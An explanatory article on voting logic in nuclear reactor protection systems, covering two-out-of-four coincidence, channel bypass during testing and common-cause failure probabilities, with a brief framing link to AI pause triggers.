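# Two-out-of-four voting in reactor trip systems, testing with a channel bypassed, and what an AI pause trigger would need

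## How a reactor trip channel works

A reactor trip, also called a scram, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons and so stop the chain reaction. Operators can trip a reactor by hand, but power reactors also have a protection system that does it automatically when a measured quantity, such as cooling water pressure, reaches a limit. A faulty instrument may show a safe pressure when the real one is dangerous, or a dangerous pressure when the real one is safe. Many plants therefore measure each quantity with four separate sets of instruments and trip the reactor when any two of them show that the limit has been reached. An AI pause trigger, meaning a preset condition that halts or slows some AI development when measurements show it has been met, would also have to deal with measurement errors in either direction.

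*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a chapter from the training manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the system that the American vendor Combustion Engineering supplied for plants such as Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. These plants have pressurized water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. There, a separate body of water boils into steam that drives the turbine. A sealed containment building encloses the reactor and the steam generators. The protection system has to keep the plant within its safety limits during anticipated operational occurrences, which are upsets expected at least once in a plant's life, such as a sudden stop of the turbine or a complete loss of power from the grid. Two of the safety limits protect the metal cladding around the fuel from overheating, and another protects the vessel and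 pipes from excess pressure.

The system trips the reactor on any of ten variables. Each has a setpoint, the measured value at which a channel votes to trip. Coolant flow has a setpoint of 95 percent, and pressure in the containment building has one of 2.8 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Pressure in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure of the reactor coolant, has a setpoint of 2,400 pounds per square inch, or about 165 bar. The setpoint for reactor power changes with the power and sits about 10 percentage points above it. It falls automatically as power falls, but an operator has to raise it step by step with push buttons as power rises, so that the setpoint is still low if power surges unintentionally from a low level.

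### From the sensor to the rods

A channel is the complete measuring chain for one variable, from sensor to trip vote. Pressurizer pressure, for example, has four channels, A to D, each with its own pressure transmitter. Engineers also use "channel" for a group of these chains. In the NRC's 2002 *Reliability Study* of Combustion Engineering systems, "protective channel A" covers between ten and sixteen of them. Combustion Engineering gave the protection system its own detectors, separate from those used for normal plant control, so that a fault in the control system cannot disable the trip.

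Each transmitter sends its signal to a bistable, which compares the measurement with the setpoint and produces the vote. The bistable contains seven relays. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds in one position while current flows through its coil. When the current stops, the switch moves to its other position. While the pressure is below the setpoint, the bistable keeps current flowing through all its relays. At 2,350 pounds per square inch, it raises a warning called a pre-trip. At 2,400, the output of its trip comparator drops to zero and the relays release. Three of them pass the vote on, and two others operate an indicator lamp and the control room alarms.

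The votes go to six circuits called logic matrices, each of which checks whether a particular pair of channels has both voted to trip. Each matrix has four relays, one for each of the control relays K1 to K4. Each matrix relay controls one contact in the circuit of its control relay. K1's circuit therefore has six contacts in series, one from each matrix, and K1 loses its current if any of them opens. When both channels in a pair vote to trip, their matrix alone releases all four control relays.

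The control relays open the trip breakers, which are large switches on the lines that power the control rod drives. Eight breakers take part in a trip, and each control relay opens two of them. A breaker has two mechanisms for opening. Its undervoltage coil holds the breaker closed while the coil has power, and the breaker springs open when that power is lost. Its shunt trip coil opens the breaker when the coil receives power. When a control relay releases, it cuts power to the undervoltage coil and connects power to the shunt trip coil, and either action is enough to open the breaker.

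Two motor-generator sets, each able to carry the whole load, power the electromagnetic jacks that hold the control rods above the core. The power passes through the breakers to the jacks along two paths, and either path alone can keep the rods up. K1 and K2 can each cut the first path, and K3 and K4 can each cut the second. A trip requires both paths to be cut, so that the jacks lose power and the rods fall into the core. A typical Combustion Engineering plant has 89 control rods, according to the NRC study, and a trip releases 76 of them.

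### Six pairs of channels

A trip requires votes from any two of the four channels, which form six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Each pair has its own matrix. Each channel belongs to three pairs, so each bistable needs three relays for its vote. Channel C's relays, for example, operate contacts in the AC, BC and CD matrices.

Each matrix is wired like a ladder. In matrix AB, one rail carries a contact for each of channel A's variables, connected in series, and the other carries channel B's contacts in the same order. Rungs join the rails between each variable and the next. The four matrix relays stay energized only while current can flow the length of the ladder, and it can take either rail between rungs.

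Suppose reactor power climbs and channel A reaches the overpower setpoint first. Its three relays release, opening the overpower contact on A's side of matrices AB, AC and AD, and three lamps light on the front of A's bistable. In matrix AB, current bypasses the open contact by crossing a rung to B's rail and flowing through B's closed overpower contact, so all four matrix relays stay energized. The same happens in AC and AD, and the reactor keeps running although one channel has voted to trip.

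Then channel B reaches its setpoint too, and its overpower contacts open in AB, BC and BD. Matrix AB now has a gap in both rails at the same level of the ladder, so no rung can carry current around them. The current stops, the four matrix relays release, the control relays follow, the breakers open and the rods fall. The other matrices don't contribute to this trip, because AC, AD, BC and BD have a gap on one rail only and CD has none. If channel C had reached its setpoint second instead of B, matrix AC would have caused the trip in the same way.

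### Why the two votes must concern the same variable

The NRC manual illustrates another property of the ladder with a leak in which one steam generator slowly loses pressure and releases steam into the containment building. Pressure in the building rises, and channel A is the first to vote to trip, on high containment pressure at 2.8 pounds per square inch. Channel C then votes to trip on low steam generator pressure, at 703 pounds per square inch. With these two votes, matrix AC has an open contact on each rail.

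The reactor does not trip. A's gap is at the level for containment pressure and C's is at the level for steam generator pressure, with rungs in between. The current passes A's gap on C's rail, then crosses a rung and passes C's gap on A's rail. The reactor trips only when channel D also registers low steam generator pressure, which puts two gaps at the same level in matrix CD. Engineers use the term "coincidence" for this requirement that two channels vote on the same variable.

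Under the coincidence rule, the second vote must be a repeat measurement of the quantity behind the first. This keeps two unrelated faults from shutting down a healthy plant. If A's containment pressure instrument has drifted high and C's steam generator transmitter fails low some days later, neither reading is evidence for the other, but a system that added up votes of every kind would trip. The rule can also delay a necessary trip, as it did in the leak. Both early votes were correct and came from the same real event. An engineer looking at the two readings together might well have recognized a steam leak, but the matrix cannot combine different symptoms, so the plant kept running until a third channel voted. The delay should normally be short, since a real fall in pressure reaches all four transmitters.

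The indicator lamps draw power from the same source as the matrix relays, so when two gaps line up, any lit lamps below them on the ladder go dark. Those lamps belong to higher-numbered variables, so after a trip only the lowest-numbered lamps remain lit, and operators cannot tell from the front panels which variable tripped the reactor first.

### Why a loss of power counts as a vote

At almost every step so far, the presence of current means "keep running" and its absence means "trip". This is called a de-energize-to-trip design. A broken wire or a dead power supply has the same effect on the next device in the chain as a real vote to trip, and if the whole protection system loses power, the reactor trips. The shunt trip coil is the exception because it needs power to act, but it only duplicates the undervoltage coil, which acts when it loses power. Criterion 23 of *Appendix A to Part 50*,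 the NRC's general design criteria for US nuclear plants, requires a protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, when it loses energy or becomes disconnected.

The principle does not protect against a relay whose contacts stick together, or a transmitter that keeps reporting a normal pressure whatever the real pressure is. The NRC study distinguishes a bistable that opens its contacts without a valid signal, which is a fail-safe failure, from one that does not open them on a valid signal, which is non-fail-safe. A fail-safe failure is a nuisance but is obvious when it happens, while a non-fail-safe failure may stay hidden until someone tests the channel or the plant needs it.

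The designers spread the system over four separate 120-volt supplies, or buses, so that a single power failure, such as one from a blown fuse, would not shut down the plant. When bus 1 fails, control relay K1 releases and opens its two breakers. The failure also cuts the current to some of the matrix relays, one of which makes K2 release. K2's breakers are on the same path that K1 has already cut. K3 and K4 still have power, so the second path to the rod drives stays live and the rods stay up. The system can still trip when needed, and now only K3 or K4 has to release.

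Half of the plant's breakers are now open, though. In the three matrices that include channel A, every contact on A's side is also open, so A is in effect voting to trip on every variable. One more vote from B, C or D, on any variable, would trip the reactor. Losing one bus therefore leaves the plant well protected against a real emergency but more likely to trip on a false alarm.

### Two errors and the single-failure criterion

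A protection system can fail to shut down the reactor when a limit has actually been reached, which is called a missed trip, or shut it down when no limit has been reached, which is called a spurious trip.

The missed trip is by far the more dangerous of the two. Engineers call the main case an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), a foreseeable plant upset in which the reactor fails to trip. The NRC manual describes how one might unfold. The pumps that feed water to the steam generators stop or slow down, so the plant removes heat at 5 percent of the full rate while the core still produces it at 100 percent. The coolant heats up and its pressure rises. Above 3,500 pounds per square inch, the lid of the reactor vessel could lift and probably would not seat properly again. Many steam generator tubes could burst. The pressure might also deform the valves that let in emergency cooling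 water and jam them shut. Operators could then be unable to cool the core, and the fuel could melt. Before that happens, they can try to shut down the reactor themselves. The procedure at Calvert Cliffs is to trip it by hand, cut the power from the motor-generator sets, and inject boron, which absorbs neutrons as the control rods do.

In a spurious trip, the trip circuits stop the turbine as well as the reactor, so the plant stops producing electricity and loses money, and the crew must manage a sudden shutdown and later a restart. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, also require the operating company to notify the NRC within four hours of any unplanned trip of a running reactor and to submit a written report within 60 days. A missed trip could damage the core, which would be far worse, but it can occur only when the plant is already in difficulty, whereas a spurious trip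 can occur during normal operation.

The regulations address the missed trip through the single-failure criterion, which requires that no single failure prevent the protective action. If one occurrence, such as a fire, disables several components, those failures count as one. This requirement appears in Criterion 21 of Appendix A, which also requires that taking a channel out of service not reduce redundancy below the required minimum, unless the designers can show by other means that the system is still reliable enough. Operators do take channels out of service for testing, using a key that blocks one channel's vote during the test.

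The Combustion Engineering design meets the requirement at each stage. If one transmitter sticks at a normal reading, the other three can still supply two votes. If K1 fails to release, K2 can cut the same path, and if a breaker's undervoltage coil jams, its shunt trip coil can open the breaker. A fault shared by the redundant parts, such as a manufacturing flaw in all four transmitters, is harder to protect against. The introduction to Appendix A lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which the NRC has not yet defined suitable requirements.

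Criterion 21 also does not cover spurious trips. A protection system would satisfy the single-failure criterion even if any one faulty sensor could shut down the plant, as long as no single fault could stop the system from tripping when it should.

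## Why four channels and two votes

The designers of a protection system have to choose how many channels measure each variable and how many of them must vote to trip the reactor. Engineers write this choice as k-out-of-n, where n is the number of channels and k is the number of votes needed. The NRC manual derives the two-out-of-four arrangement by starting with a single channel and removing one weakness at a time.

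### From one channel to four

If a plant had only one transmitter for pressurizer pressure and it stuck at a normal reading, the pressure could climb past the trip setpoint while the reactor kept running. The single-failure criterion forbids a design in which one fault can prevent a trip.

A second transmitter removes this weakness if either one can trip the reactor alone. In this one-out-of-two system, a stuck transmitter doesn't prevent a trip as long as the other works. But a falsely high reading from either transmitter can now shut down the plant. The plant also has to rely on one transmitter while technicians test the other.

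The designers could instead require both transmitters to vote for a trip. A two-out-of-two system doesn't trip on a single false alarm, but either transmitter can block a necessary trip if it sticks. When two instruments disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong, so the designers have to decide in advance whether they would rather risk a false trip or a missed one.

A third transmitter resolves a disagreement between two. In a two-out-of-three system, a single failed transmitter can neither prevent a needed trip nor cause an unnecessary one. If one sticks at a normal reading, the other two can still supply the two votes needed. If one reads falsely high, its single vote isn't enough to trip the reactor.

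Engineers at Hanford, a US nuclear site in Washington State, reached the same rule, but they started with alarms that any single detector could set off. *Coincidence Logic Modules for Criticality Alarming* describes these alarms, which warn workers of an accidental chain reaction. New federal guidelines required at least two detectors in each zone and a response from at least two before the alarm sounded, which made false alarms much less likely. But with only two detectors, one failed detector would have kept the alarm from sounding, so the site's contractor specified at least three per zone, with any two able to set it off.

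The remaining weakness of two-out-of-three voting appears during testing. Operators put the channel under test into a tripped state, which supplies one of the two necessary votes. Either of the other channels can then trip the reactor alone, so a single false reading is enough to cause a trip, as in a one-out-of-two system. With a fourth channel, operators can instead block the vote of the channel under test and leave the other three working as a two-out-of-three system. The NRC manual's only argument for the fourth channel is that it preserves the good properties of three channels while one is out of service.

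Calvert Cliffs also uses the two-out-of-four rule outside its main protection system. A separate backup, which the plant added to deal with ATWS, cuts power to the control rods when at least two of four channels show a pressurizer pressure above 2,450 pounds per square inch. Westinghouse reactors, however, have between two and four instruments for each protective function, according to the NRC.

### The formulas for independent channels

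Engineers can determine without calculation which single faults each system can survive, but to compare the systems further, they need the probability that several channels fail together.

Let p be the probability that a channel fails to vote when it should, and q the probability that, at a given moment, a channel is voting to trip when it should not. Assume for now that the channels are identical and independent, so a fault in one does not make a fault in another more likely.

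A two-out-of-four system can lose two channels and still trip, because the other two can supply the required votes. If a third channel fails, the system misses the trip. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university slides on safety systems by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the general rule that a k-out-of-n system fails when n − k + 1 of its channels fail.

For any particular three channels, the probability that all of them fail is p × p × p. Four different sets of three could do it: ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. The probability of a missed trip is therefore about 4p³. A spurious trip takes only two false votes, and any of the six pairs of channels can supply them, so its probability is about 6q². In general:

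Missed trip ≈ C(n, n − k + 1) × p^(n − k + 1)

Spurious trip ≈ C(n, k) × q^k

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m channels from n. The formulas overcount cases in which more channels fail than necessary, but the error is only about 0.1 percent for the values below.

The NRC study of Combustion Engineering plants provides a realistic value for p. It found five failures to trip in 15,262 bistable tests, and raised this to a weighted count of seven to allow for reports that left the kind of failure unclear. The mean estimate was 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 2,000 demands. A complete channel also needs a working transmitter, but a pressure transmitter adds only about 1 × 10⁻⁴, so the bistable alone is a fair approximation.

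The study did not count faults that only cause spurious trips, so it gives no matching value for q. The table uses 1 × 10⁻³ as an illustration. A channel would have this value if it voted falsely once a year and each repair took just under nine hours.

| Voting rule | Probability of a missed trip when one is needed | Probability of a false trip condition at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | p = 5 × 10⁻⁴ | q = 1 × 10⁻³ |
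| One-out-of-two | p² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2q = 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Two-out-of-two | 2p = 1 × 10⁻³ | q² = 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two-out-of-three | 3p² = 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3q² = 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two-out-of-four | 4p³ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6q² = 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three-out-of-four | 6p² = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4q³ = 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

With two channels, designers can make one error very rare only by making the other about twice as likely as with a single channel. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both errors, cutting missed trips by a factor of about 670 and false trip conditions by a factor of about 330 compared with a single channel.

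### What the fourth channel changes

Going from two-out-of-three to two-out-of-four voting doubles the spurious trips but cuts the missed trips 1,500-fold. A spurious trip still takes two false votes, so its probability remains a multiple of q² and doubles because the number of possible pairs grows from three to six. A missed trip now takes three failed channels instead of two, so its probability gains another factor of p, which is one in 2,000, while the number of possible combinations rises only from three to four.

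Requiring three votes out of four instead of two would make spurious trips 1,500 times rarer but missed trips 3,000 times more common. Three-out-of-four voting would also miss twice as many trips as two-out-of-three, despite the extra channel, because any two failures among the four channels could block a trip.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives a formula for how often a plant would shut down for no reason, which these probabilities do not show. If each channel votes falsely λ times a year and each repair takes r years, independent faults trip a k-out-of-n system spuriously about k × C(n, k) × λ^k × r^(k − 1) times a year. With one false vote per channel a year and a repair time of a thousandth of a year, a one-out-of-two system trips spuriously twice a year, a two-out-of-three system about once in 167 years, and a two-out-of-four system about once in 83 years. These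 figures are for one variable. A plant with ten such variables would have ten times as many spurious trips, or about one every eight years with two-out-of-four.

Ye derives the rate by treating "trip when needed" and "do not trip when not needed" as separate functions of the same equipment. A two-out-of-four system can trip if any two channels work, but it avoids a spurious trip only if at least three of the four do not vote falsely. Ye found that a technical report from the industry body ISA gives a wrong spurious trip formula for two-out-of-four because it does not make this distinction.

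If the plant really needs this trip once a year, the fourth channel for a single variable prevents about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ missed trips a year and adds 0.006 spurious ones, or about 8,000 spurious trips for each missed trip prevented. On these figures, and leaving testing aside, the channel is worth having only if a missed trip is at least 8,000 times as bad as a spurious one. That may well be true of an event that can melt the core, but deciding so requires a judgment about consequences, which the voting formulas don't include.

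Ye points out that frequent false trips also undermine operators' trust in a safety system, and that operators may respond by bypassing it, temporarily or permanently. Each investigation and restart gives people more chances to make a mistake. A high rate of false trips can therefore lead to failures to trip when a trip is needed.

### Four sensors wired in pairs

Many boiling water reactors, in which the water boils inside the reactor vessel, also have four sensors for most trip variables but combine the votes differently. Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric RPS System Description* uses Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania as its example. Channels A and C feed one trip system, and channels B and D feed the other. A vote from either channel in a pair trips that pair's system, and the reactor trips when both systems have tripped. Engineers call this "one-out-of-two taken twice".

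Each control rod has a hydraulic unit with two pilot valves, and each trip system controls one of them. When both valves lose power, they release the air pressure that holds two larger valves shut. The larger valves open, and stored water pushes the rod up into the core. If only one pilot valve loses power, the rod stays where it is. High pressure readings in A and B therefore trip the reactor, while the same readings in A and C produce only a half trip.

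Lochbaum (2013) explains in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* that two votes are enough only if they come from different pairs, but three are always enough, because any three channels include at least one from each pair. The arrangement therefore still tolerates one failed sensor, but two failures in the same pair can disable it. If A and C both stick at normal readings, their trip system never trips, even if B and D both vote to trip.

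The system misses a trip if A and C both fail or if B and D both fail, which has a probability of about 2p², or 5 × 10⁻⁷. It trips spuriously if at least one channel in each pair votes falsely. Four of the six possible pairs of false votes meet this condition (AB, AD, BC and CD), so the probability is about 4q², or 4 × 10⁻⁶.

For a single variable, this wiring has a third fewer spurious trips than two-out-of-four but 1,000 times as many missed trips, with the same number of sensors. Its rates are much closer to those of two-out-of-three, which needs only three sensors. A fourth channel helps mainly because it can replace any of the others, but in this wiring a sensor in one pair cannot replace a sensor in the other.

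Unlike the Combustion Engineering plants, the boiling water design also doesn't require both votes to concern the same variable. Lochbaum notes that a vote on reactor pressure in one trip system and a vote on containment pressure in the other are enough to trip the reactor.

The effect on spurious trips can be large. With ten variables, each with a q of 1 × 10⁻³, the probabilities for the separate variables under the Combustion Engineering rule add up to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. In the boiling water arrangement, each trip system has twenty sensors that could trip it falsely, so the probability that both systems trip falsely is about (20q)², or 4 × 10⁻⁴. That is almost seven times the Combustion Engineering figure, even though the boiling water arrangement has the lower probability of a spurious trip when there is only one variable.

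Manual trips at Peach Bottom use two-out-of-two voting. An operator has to use both switches, so one accidental press does not shut down the plant, but one broken switch can block a manual trip.

### Why the smallest figures are not credible

The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for two-out-of-four means one missed trip in two billion demands, which no operating record could confirm. The NRC study counted 612 unplanned trips at Combustion Engineering plants from 1984 through 1998, with no failure of the whole protection system. With 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only failure probabilities above about 0.5 percent, roughly ten million times the calculated figure.

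The estimate of p is uncertain. The study's 90 percent range for a bistable runs from 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, a factor of about 50. Because the two-out-of-four formula cubes p, the range for the probability of a missed trip spans a factor of about 150,000. Even the top of that range is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, or one missed trip in about 43 million demands, so uncertainty about a single bistable does not make the system's failure probability substantial. A more serious doubt is whether the bistables fail independently, as the formula assumes when it multiplies p by itself.

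The timing of tests already weakens that assumption a little. A hidden fault stays in place until the next test, so a channel is more likely to be faulty just before a test than just after one. If technicians test all the channels at the same time, all of them are least reliable together. Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas then give a missed trip probability for two-out-of-four of twice 4p³, or 1 × 10⁻⁹ with the same average p. For two-out-of-three, the probability rises by only a third.

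Shared causes of failure have a much larger effect. All four channels may use the same model of transmitter, calibrated by the same technician from the same faulty instructions. An engineer who found one transmitter out of adjustment for that reason would put the chance of a fault in the next one higher than one in 2,000.

The smallest figures in the table are the most sensitive to shared causes of failure. Suppose a shared cause disables every channel in one demand out of a million. The probability of a missed trip with two-out-of-three rises from 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.75 × 10⁻⁶, a little more than double. With two-out-of-four it rises about 2,000-fold, to almost exactly one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause, so a fifth or sixth channel would make almost no difference.

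Engineers often represent shared causes with a beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that affect all channels at once. Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a two-out-of-three system with a beta factor of 10 percent. Each channel fails once in a million hours on average, and technicians test it once a year. Shared causes account for about 87 percent of the system's unavailability, even though they cause only one in ten of each channel's failures.

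If the same 10 percent applies to the bistable figures in the table, the probability of a missed trip is 5.06 × 10⁻⁵ with two-out-of-three voting and 5.00 × 10⁻⁵ with two-out-of-four. The fourth channel then reduces the probability by about 1 percent, instead of by a factor of 1,500. The operating data also point to shared causes. In the NRC study, the estimated probability that a shared cause disables three of four bistables was 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 14,000 times the probability that three fail independently.

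The same objection applies to spurious trips. The NRC notes that a common-cause failure can set off a safety function without a valid demand as well as disable it. If a tenth of each channel's false votes come from a cause that affects all the channels, Ye's formula gives about one spurious trip in ten years for two-out-of-three, instead of one in 167 years. Adding the fourth channel then raises the rate by only about 5 percent, because a shared cause trips the system with three channels or four.

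The beta factor is a crude model that understates what a fourth channel can do, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. If a shared cause disables only two, a two-out-of-three system can't trip, but a two-out-of-four system still can. The fourth channel therefore still reduces missed trips, though by nothing close to a factor of 1,500. The NRC manual separately justifies the fourth channel by the need to take channels out of service for testing, which technicians can then do without leaving the plant one false vote away from a shutdown.

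## Testing one channel: bypassed or tripped

Some faults that block a channel's vote stay hidden in normal operation, so plants run scheduled tests, called surveillance tests, to find them while the reactor is at power. In the NRC study of Combustion Engineering plants, technicians found nearly all the component failures through tests or routine plant tours, and real trip demands revealed only two.

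The time between tests largely determines how unreliable a channel is. Suppose hidden faults appear at a steady rate of h a year, and technicians test the channel every T years and repair whatever they find. The probability of a fault is zero just after a test and climbs to about h × T just before the next one, so on average:

Unavailability ≈ h × T / 2

*Determination of the Optimal Surveillance Test Interval for Shutdown System Number 1* (Cho and Jiang, 2006) applies this formula to sensors, trip channels and shutoff rods. A channel that develops 0.012 hidden faults a year and is tested monthly has an unavailability of 0.012 × (1/12) / 2 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, the value of p in the previous section. Testing every three months would triple p and increase the 4p³ of two-out-of-four voting 27-fold.

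### Why a test takes away the vote

The simplest way to check a transmitter is to read all four instruments for the same variable and look for one that differs from the others. This doesn't test the bistable, which has to vote at a pressure the plant should never reach in normal operation. According to the NRC manual, technicians test the bistable by replacing the transmitter's signal with one of their own and raising or lowering it until the bistable votes. A voltmeter shows the value at which this happens, and lamps show that the relays have released.

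During the test, the bistable responds to the technician's signal instead of the reactor's pressure, so it will miss a real rise in pressure and will vote to trip when nothing is wrong. The plant therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for how to count that vote. Operators can bypass the channel, which blocks its vote, or leave it tripped, which supplies one vote to trip for as long as the test lasts.

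Combustion Engineering plants use the bypass. A technician turns a key that closes contacts in parallel with the bistable's contacts in its three matrices, so current can pass whatever the bistable does. The bypass covers only one variable. If channel A's vote on steam generator level is blocked, A still votes on pressure, and B, C and D still vote on level. Because the hardware would accept a second key for the same variable in another channel, the plant keeps only one key for each variable, and its technical specifications, the operating rules attached to its license, forbid a second bypass.

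Technicians can test the trip breakers without choosing between bypass and trip. They let one control relay open its two breakers, and the rods stay up because the second power path still carries current. The breakers under test are already in the position a trip requires. The NRC study therefore assumes that breaker tests cause no loss of protection, but it counts a channel under test as bypassed.

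### Four channels and three channels compared

Bypassing a channel turns two-out-of-four voting into two-out-of-three. Leaving the channel tripped turns it into one-out-of-three, because any one of the other channels can then supply the second vote. The table uses the same values as before, p = 5 × 10⁻⁴ for a failure to vote and q = 1 × 10⁻³ for a false vote.

| State of the channels | Rule for the remaining channels | Probability of a missed trip when one is needed | Probability of a false trip condition at a given moment |
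|---|---|---|---|
| Four channels, no test | Two-out-of-four | 4p³ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6q² = 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Four channels, one bypassed | Two-out-of-three | 3p² = 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3q² = 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Four channels, one tripped | One-out-of-three | p³ = 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3q = 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Three channels, no test | Two-out-of-three | 3p² = 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3q² = 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three channels, one bypassed | Two-out-of-two | 2p = 1 × 10⁻³ | q² = 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
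| Three channels, one tripped | One-out-of-two | p² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2q = 2 × 10⁻³ |

In a four-channel plant, bypassing one channel halves the probability of a false trip condition but makes a missed trip 1,500 times as likely. Leaving the channel tripped makes a missed trip a quarter as likely but a false trip condition 500 times as likely.

A three-channel plant tests with the channel tripped because it can hardly use a bypass. Bypassing one channel would leave two-out-of-two voting, in which one fault can block the trip. The probability of a missed trip would then be one in 1,000, twice that of a plant with only one channel.

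### How much the test hours matter

Tests take up only a small part of the month. Suppose technicians spend three hours a month on each of the four channels for one variable, one channel at a time. That makes 12 hours out of about 730, or 1.6 percent. If they test in bypass, the average probability of a missed trip is:

0.984 × (5 × 10⁻¹⁰) + 0.016 × (7.5 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻⁸

This is 25 times the figure for a hypothetical plant that never tests but has the same p. About 96 percent of it comes from the 1.6 percent of the time when a channel is bypassed. The average probability of a false trip condition falls by less than 1 percent.

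If they leave the channel tripped during tests, the missed trips fall by about 1 percent, and the average probability of a false trip condition becomes:

0.984 × (6 × 10⁻⁶) + 0.016 × (3 × 10⁻³) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁵

That is a ninefold increase. Ye's formula gives the rate of spurious trips instead of the time spent in a false trip condition, and that rate rises about fivefold, from one trip in 83 years to one in 17. This assumes, as before, that each channel casts one false vote a year, and that operators don't start a test while another channel is already voting falsely. A plant with ten such variables would go from one spurious trip in about eight years to three in five years.

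The real increase may be larger, because people are handling the instruments during a test and q is probably higher than usual. *Bypass Test Instrumentation for Comanche Peak Units 1 and 2* (Miller, 1996), a Westinghouse report on a plant in Texas, lists human error, a spurious transient and a channel failure as events that could supply the second vote during a test. Comanche Peak had been testing most of its channels in the tripped state, and Westinghouse designed permanent bypass equipment to avoid the unnecessary shutdowns. Some neutron detectors were already an exception because they used one-out-of-two voting, so leaving one tripped would have shut down the reactor.

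Including the tests also strengthens the case for a fourth channel, which doubles the spurious trips when testing is left out of the calculation. A three-channel plant has to test in the tripped state for nine hours a month, or 1.23 percent of the time. This gives it an average missed-trip probability of 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ and a false-trip probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. A four-channel plant that tests in bypass has a missed-trip probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁸, about 60 times lower, and a false-trip probability of 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, more than four times lower.

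A four-channel plant can still test a channel in the tripped state instead of bypassing it. If the plant needs this trip once a year, testing this way prevents about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ missed trips a year and adds about 0.048 spurious ones. That is about four million spurious trips for each missed trip prevented, assuming the channels fail independently.

### One channel failed and another under test

A channel can come due for testing while another is waiting for repair. Suppose channel C's transmitter has failed and technicians need to test channel A. Only B and D are still measuring the reactor, and the operators can either bypass or trip each of the other two, which gives four combinations.

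| Failed channel C | Channel A under test | Votes needed from B and D | Missed trip | False trip condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | Bypassed | Both | 2p = 1 × 10⁻³ | q² = 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tripped | Bypassed | Either one | p² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2q = 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Bypassed | Tripped | Either one | p² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2q = 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Tripped | Tripped | None | Cannot occur | The reactor trips at once |

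Bypassing two channels leaves the plant exposed to a single fault, and tripping two shuts it down, so the workable choice is to bypass one and trip the other. A Westinghouse proposal, summarized in the NRC's *Issue 112*, would leave the failed channel tripped and bypass the one under test. Miller mentions the opposite option, bypassing the failed channel.

If the channel under test is then tripped, the two arrangements give the same protection during the test, but they differ between tests. A failed channel that stays tripped leaves a one-out-of-three system, in which any false vote shuts down the plant. A failed channel that stays bypassed leaves a two-out-of-three system, which tolerates one false vote and one further failure. Repairs can take much longer than tests, so a plant that wants to avoid spurious trips has a reason to prefer keeping the failed channel bypassed.

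A three-channel plant has no good option with two channels out of service. If one is bypassed and the other tripped, whether the reactor trips depends on the remaining channel alone, and the probabilities are p and q. If both are bypassed, the rule would still require two votes but only one channel could vote, so the reactor could not trip automatically on that variable.

These choices are available only for failures that someone has found. If C's bistable is stuck and nobody knows, C is in effect already bypassed, and with A bypassed too, the reactor trips only if both B and D signal a trip. The 3p² figure for a four-channel plant with one channel bypassed includes this case.

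The bypass equipment can create a hidden fault. At Comanche Peak, a contact that failed to open could keep a channel bypassed after the test ended. Technicians would have to notice this from a status light at the cabinet. The control room also has a warning window for each of the four groups of channels. A loss of power to the bypass panel for the neutron detectors is less of a concern, because the panel cannot bypass anything without power.

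### Voting rules that change as channels drop out

In the Combustion Engineering design, only a rule and a shortage of keys prevent two simultaneous bypasses. A digital system can count the bypassed channels and change the number of votes it requires. The patent *Power supply with nuclear reactor* sets out such a rule. The system normally requires m votes. Once no more than m channels remain in service, it requires one vote fewer than the number remaining. For four channels and two votes, the rule works out as follows:

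| Channels still in service | Votes needed to trip |
|---|---|
| Four | Two |
| Three | Two |
| Two | One |
| One | None: the reactor trips automatically |

Each channel has its own computer, which receives the votes and bypass states of the other three over optical fibers. It opens its breakers if at least two of the four channels vote to trip. The first bypass on a variable blocks that channel's vote. If someone then bypasses a second channel for the same variable, the system treats that as a vote to trip, so an operator doesn't have to choose to leave one channel bypassed and the other tripped.

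With two channels left, the probability of a missed trip is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ under the rule, compared with 1 × 10⁻³ if the system still required two votes. The probability of a false trip condition rises from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻³. The designers accepted this 2,000-fold increase to get a 4,000-fold reduction in the probability of a missed trip, the more dangerous error.

Other designs rule out the second bypass. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a newer Westinghouse reactor, allows operators to bypass one channel indefinitely but prohibits a second bypass. The logic automatically changes to two-out-of-three and changes back when the bypass ends. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two proposed boiling water reactors in Texas, describes interlocks that physically prevent a second bypass. Once an operator has bypassed one division's trip logic, the bypass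 switches for the other three have no effect.

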